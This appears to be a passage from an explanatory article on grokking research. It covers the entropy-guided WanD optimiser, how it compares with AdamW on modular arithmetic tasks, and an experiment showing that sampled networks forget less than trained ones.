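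### An optimiser built on the sampler

If grokking happens because the optimiser moves too directly towards low loss, an optimiser that explores more should avoid it. Zhang and colleagues built such an optimiser, WanD, from Wang–Landau molecular dynamics. It tracks entropy as a function of training loss alone, so it needs no test data. The longer a run stays at one level of loss, the harder WanD pushes it elsewhere. Random perturbations keep the run moving, and an extra term steers it towards low losses.

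On x + y modulo 67, training and test accuracy rose almost together with WanD. It took about 2,000 steps to generalise, about the same as AdamW, but ran faster, taking roughly 50 seconds per 1,000 steps compared with AdamW's 72. So on this task, WanD seems to have removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalising mostly by fitting the data later, not by generalising in fewer steps.

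The weight norm rose to about 175 during the run, so a transformer can generalise with a large norm. This contradicts a theory that explains grokking entirely by the norm reaching a suitable range. Weight decay may still contribute to the delay under AdamW, which is a different optimiser.

On x² + y with half the data, the paper reports that WanD generalised in about a third of the steps that AdamW needed. But this comparison used a mixture of WanD and AdamW whose proportions depended on the current test accuracy. A real training run can't use test accuracy, so the speedup isn't a fair measure of WanD. Zhang and colleagues call WanD a toy optimiser. It is sensitive to its settings, becomes unstable near generalisation, and has been tested only on arithmetic tasks.

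The entropy maps took far more compute than any of this training. Sampling took about 100 GPU-hours per million updates, and each map needed 20 to 80 million updates, or about 2,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours. AdamW takes less than three minutes on one GPU to run the 2,000 steps it needs on the addition task.

### Networks with equal scores that forget differently

Two networks with the same test accuracy can still differ. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer trained with AdamW with a typical one from the sampler. Both had a weight norm of 30 and scored 100% on addition modulo 67. The researchers then trained both networks on the original data plus 500 new examples, until each had also memorised the new examples.

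| New examples | Accuracy on the original test, AdamW | Accuracy on the original test, typical |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | about 75% | about 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

The typical network forgot less than the trained one, even though its weights moved further during the second stage. Its weight matrices used many more independent directions. The matrix that produces the attention queries had an effective rank, a standard measure of the number of such directions, of about 97 in the typical network and about 2 in the trained one. The extra directions may have let the typical network learn the new examples without disturbing the old rule.

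The experiment repeated the second stage with ten random seeds, but each table entry uses a single starting network, either trained or sampled, so the difference could partly reflect those two particular networks. Their training losses also differed (roughly 0.14 for AdamW and 0.37 for the typical network), so they were less closely matched than their test scores suggest.
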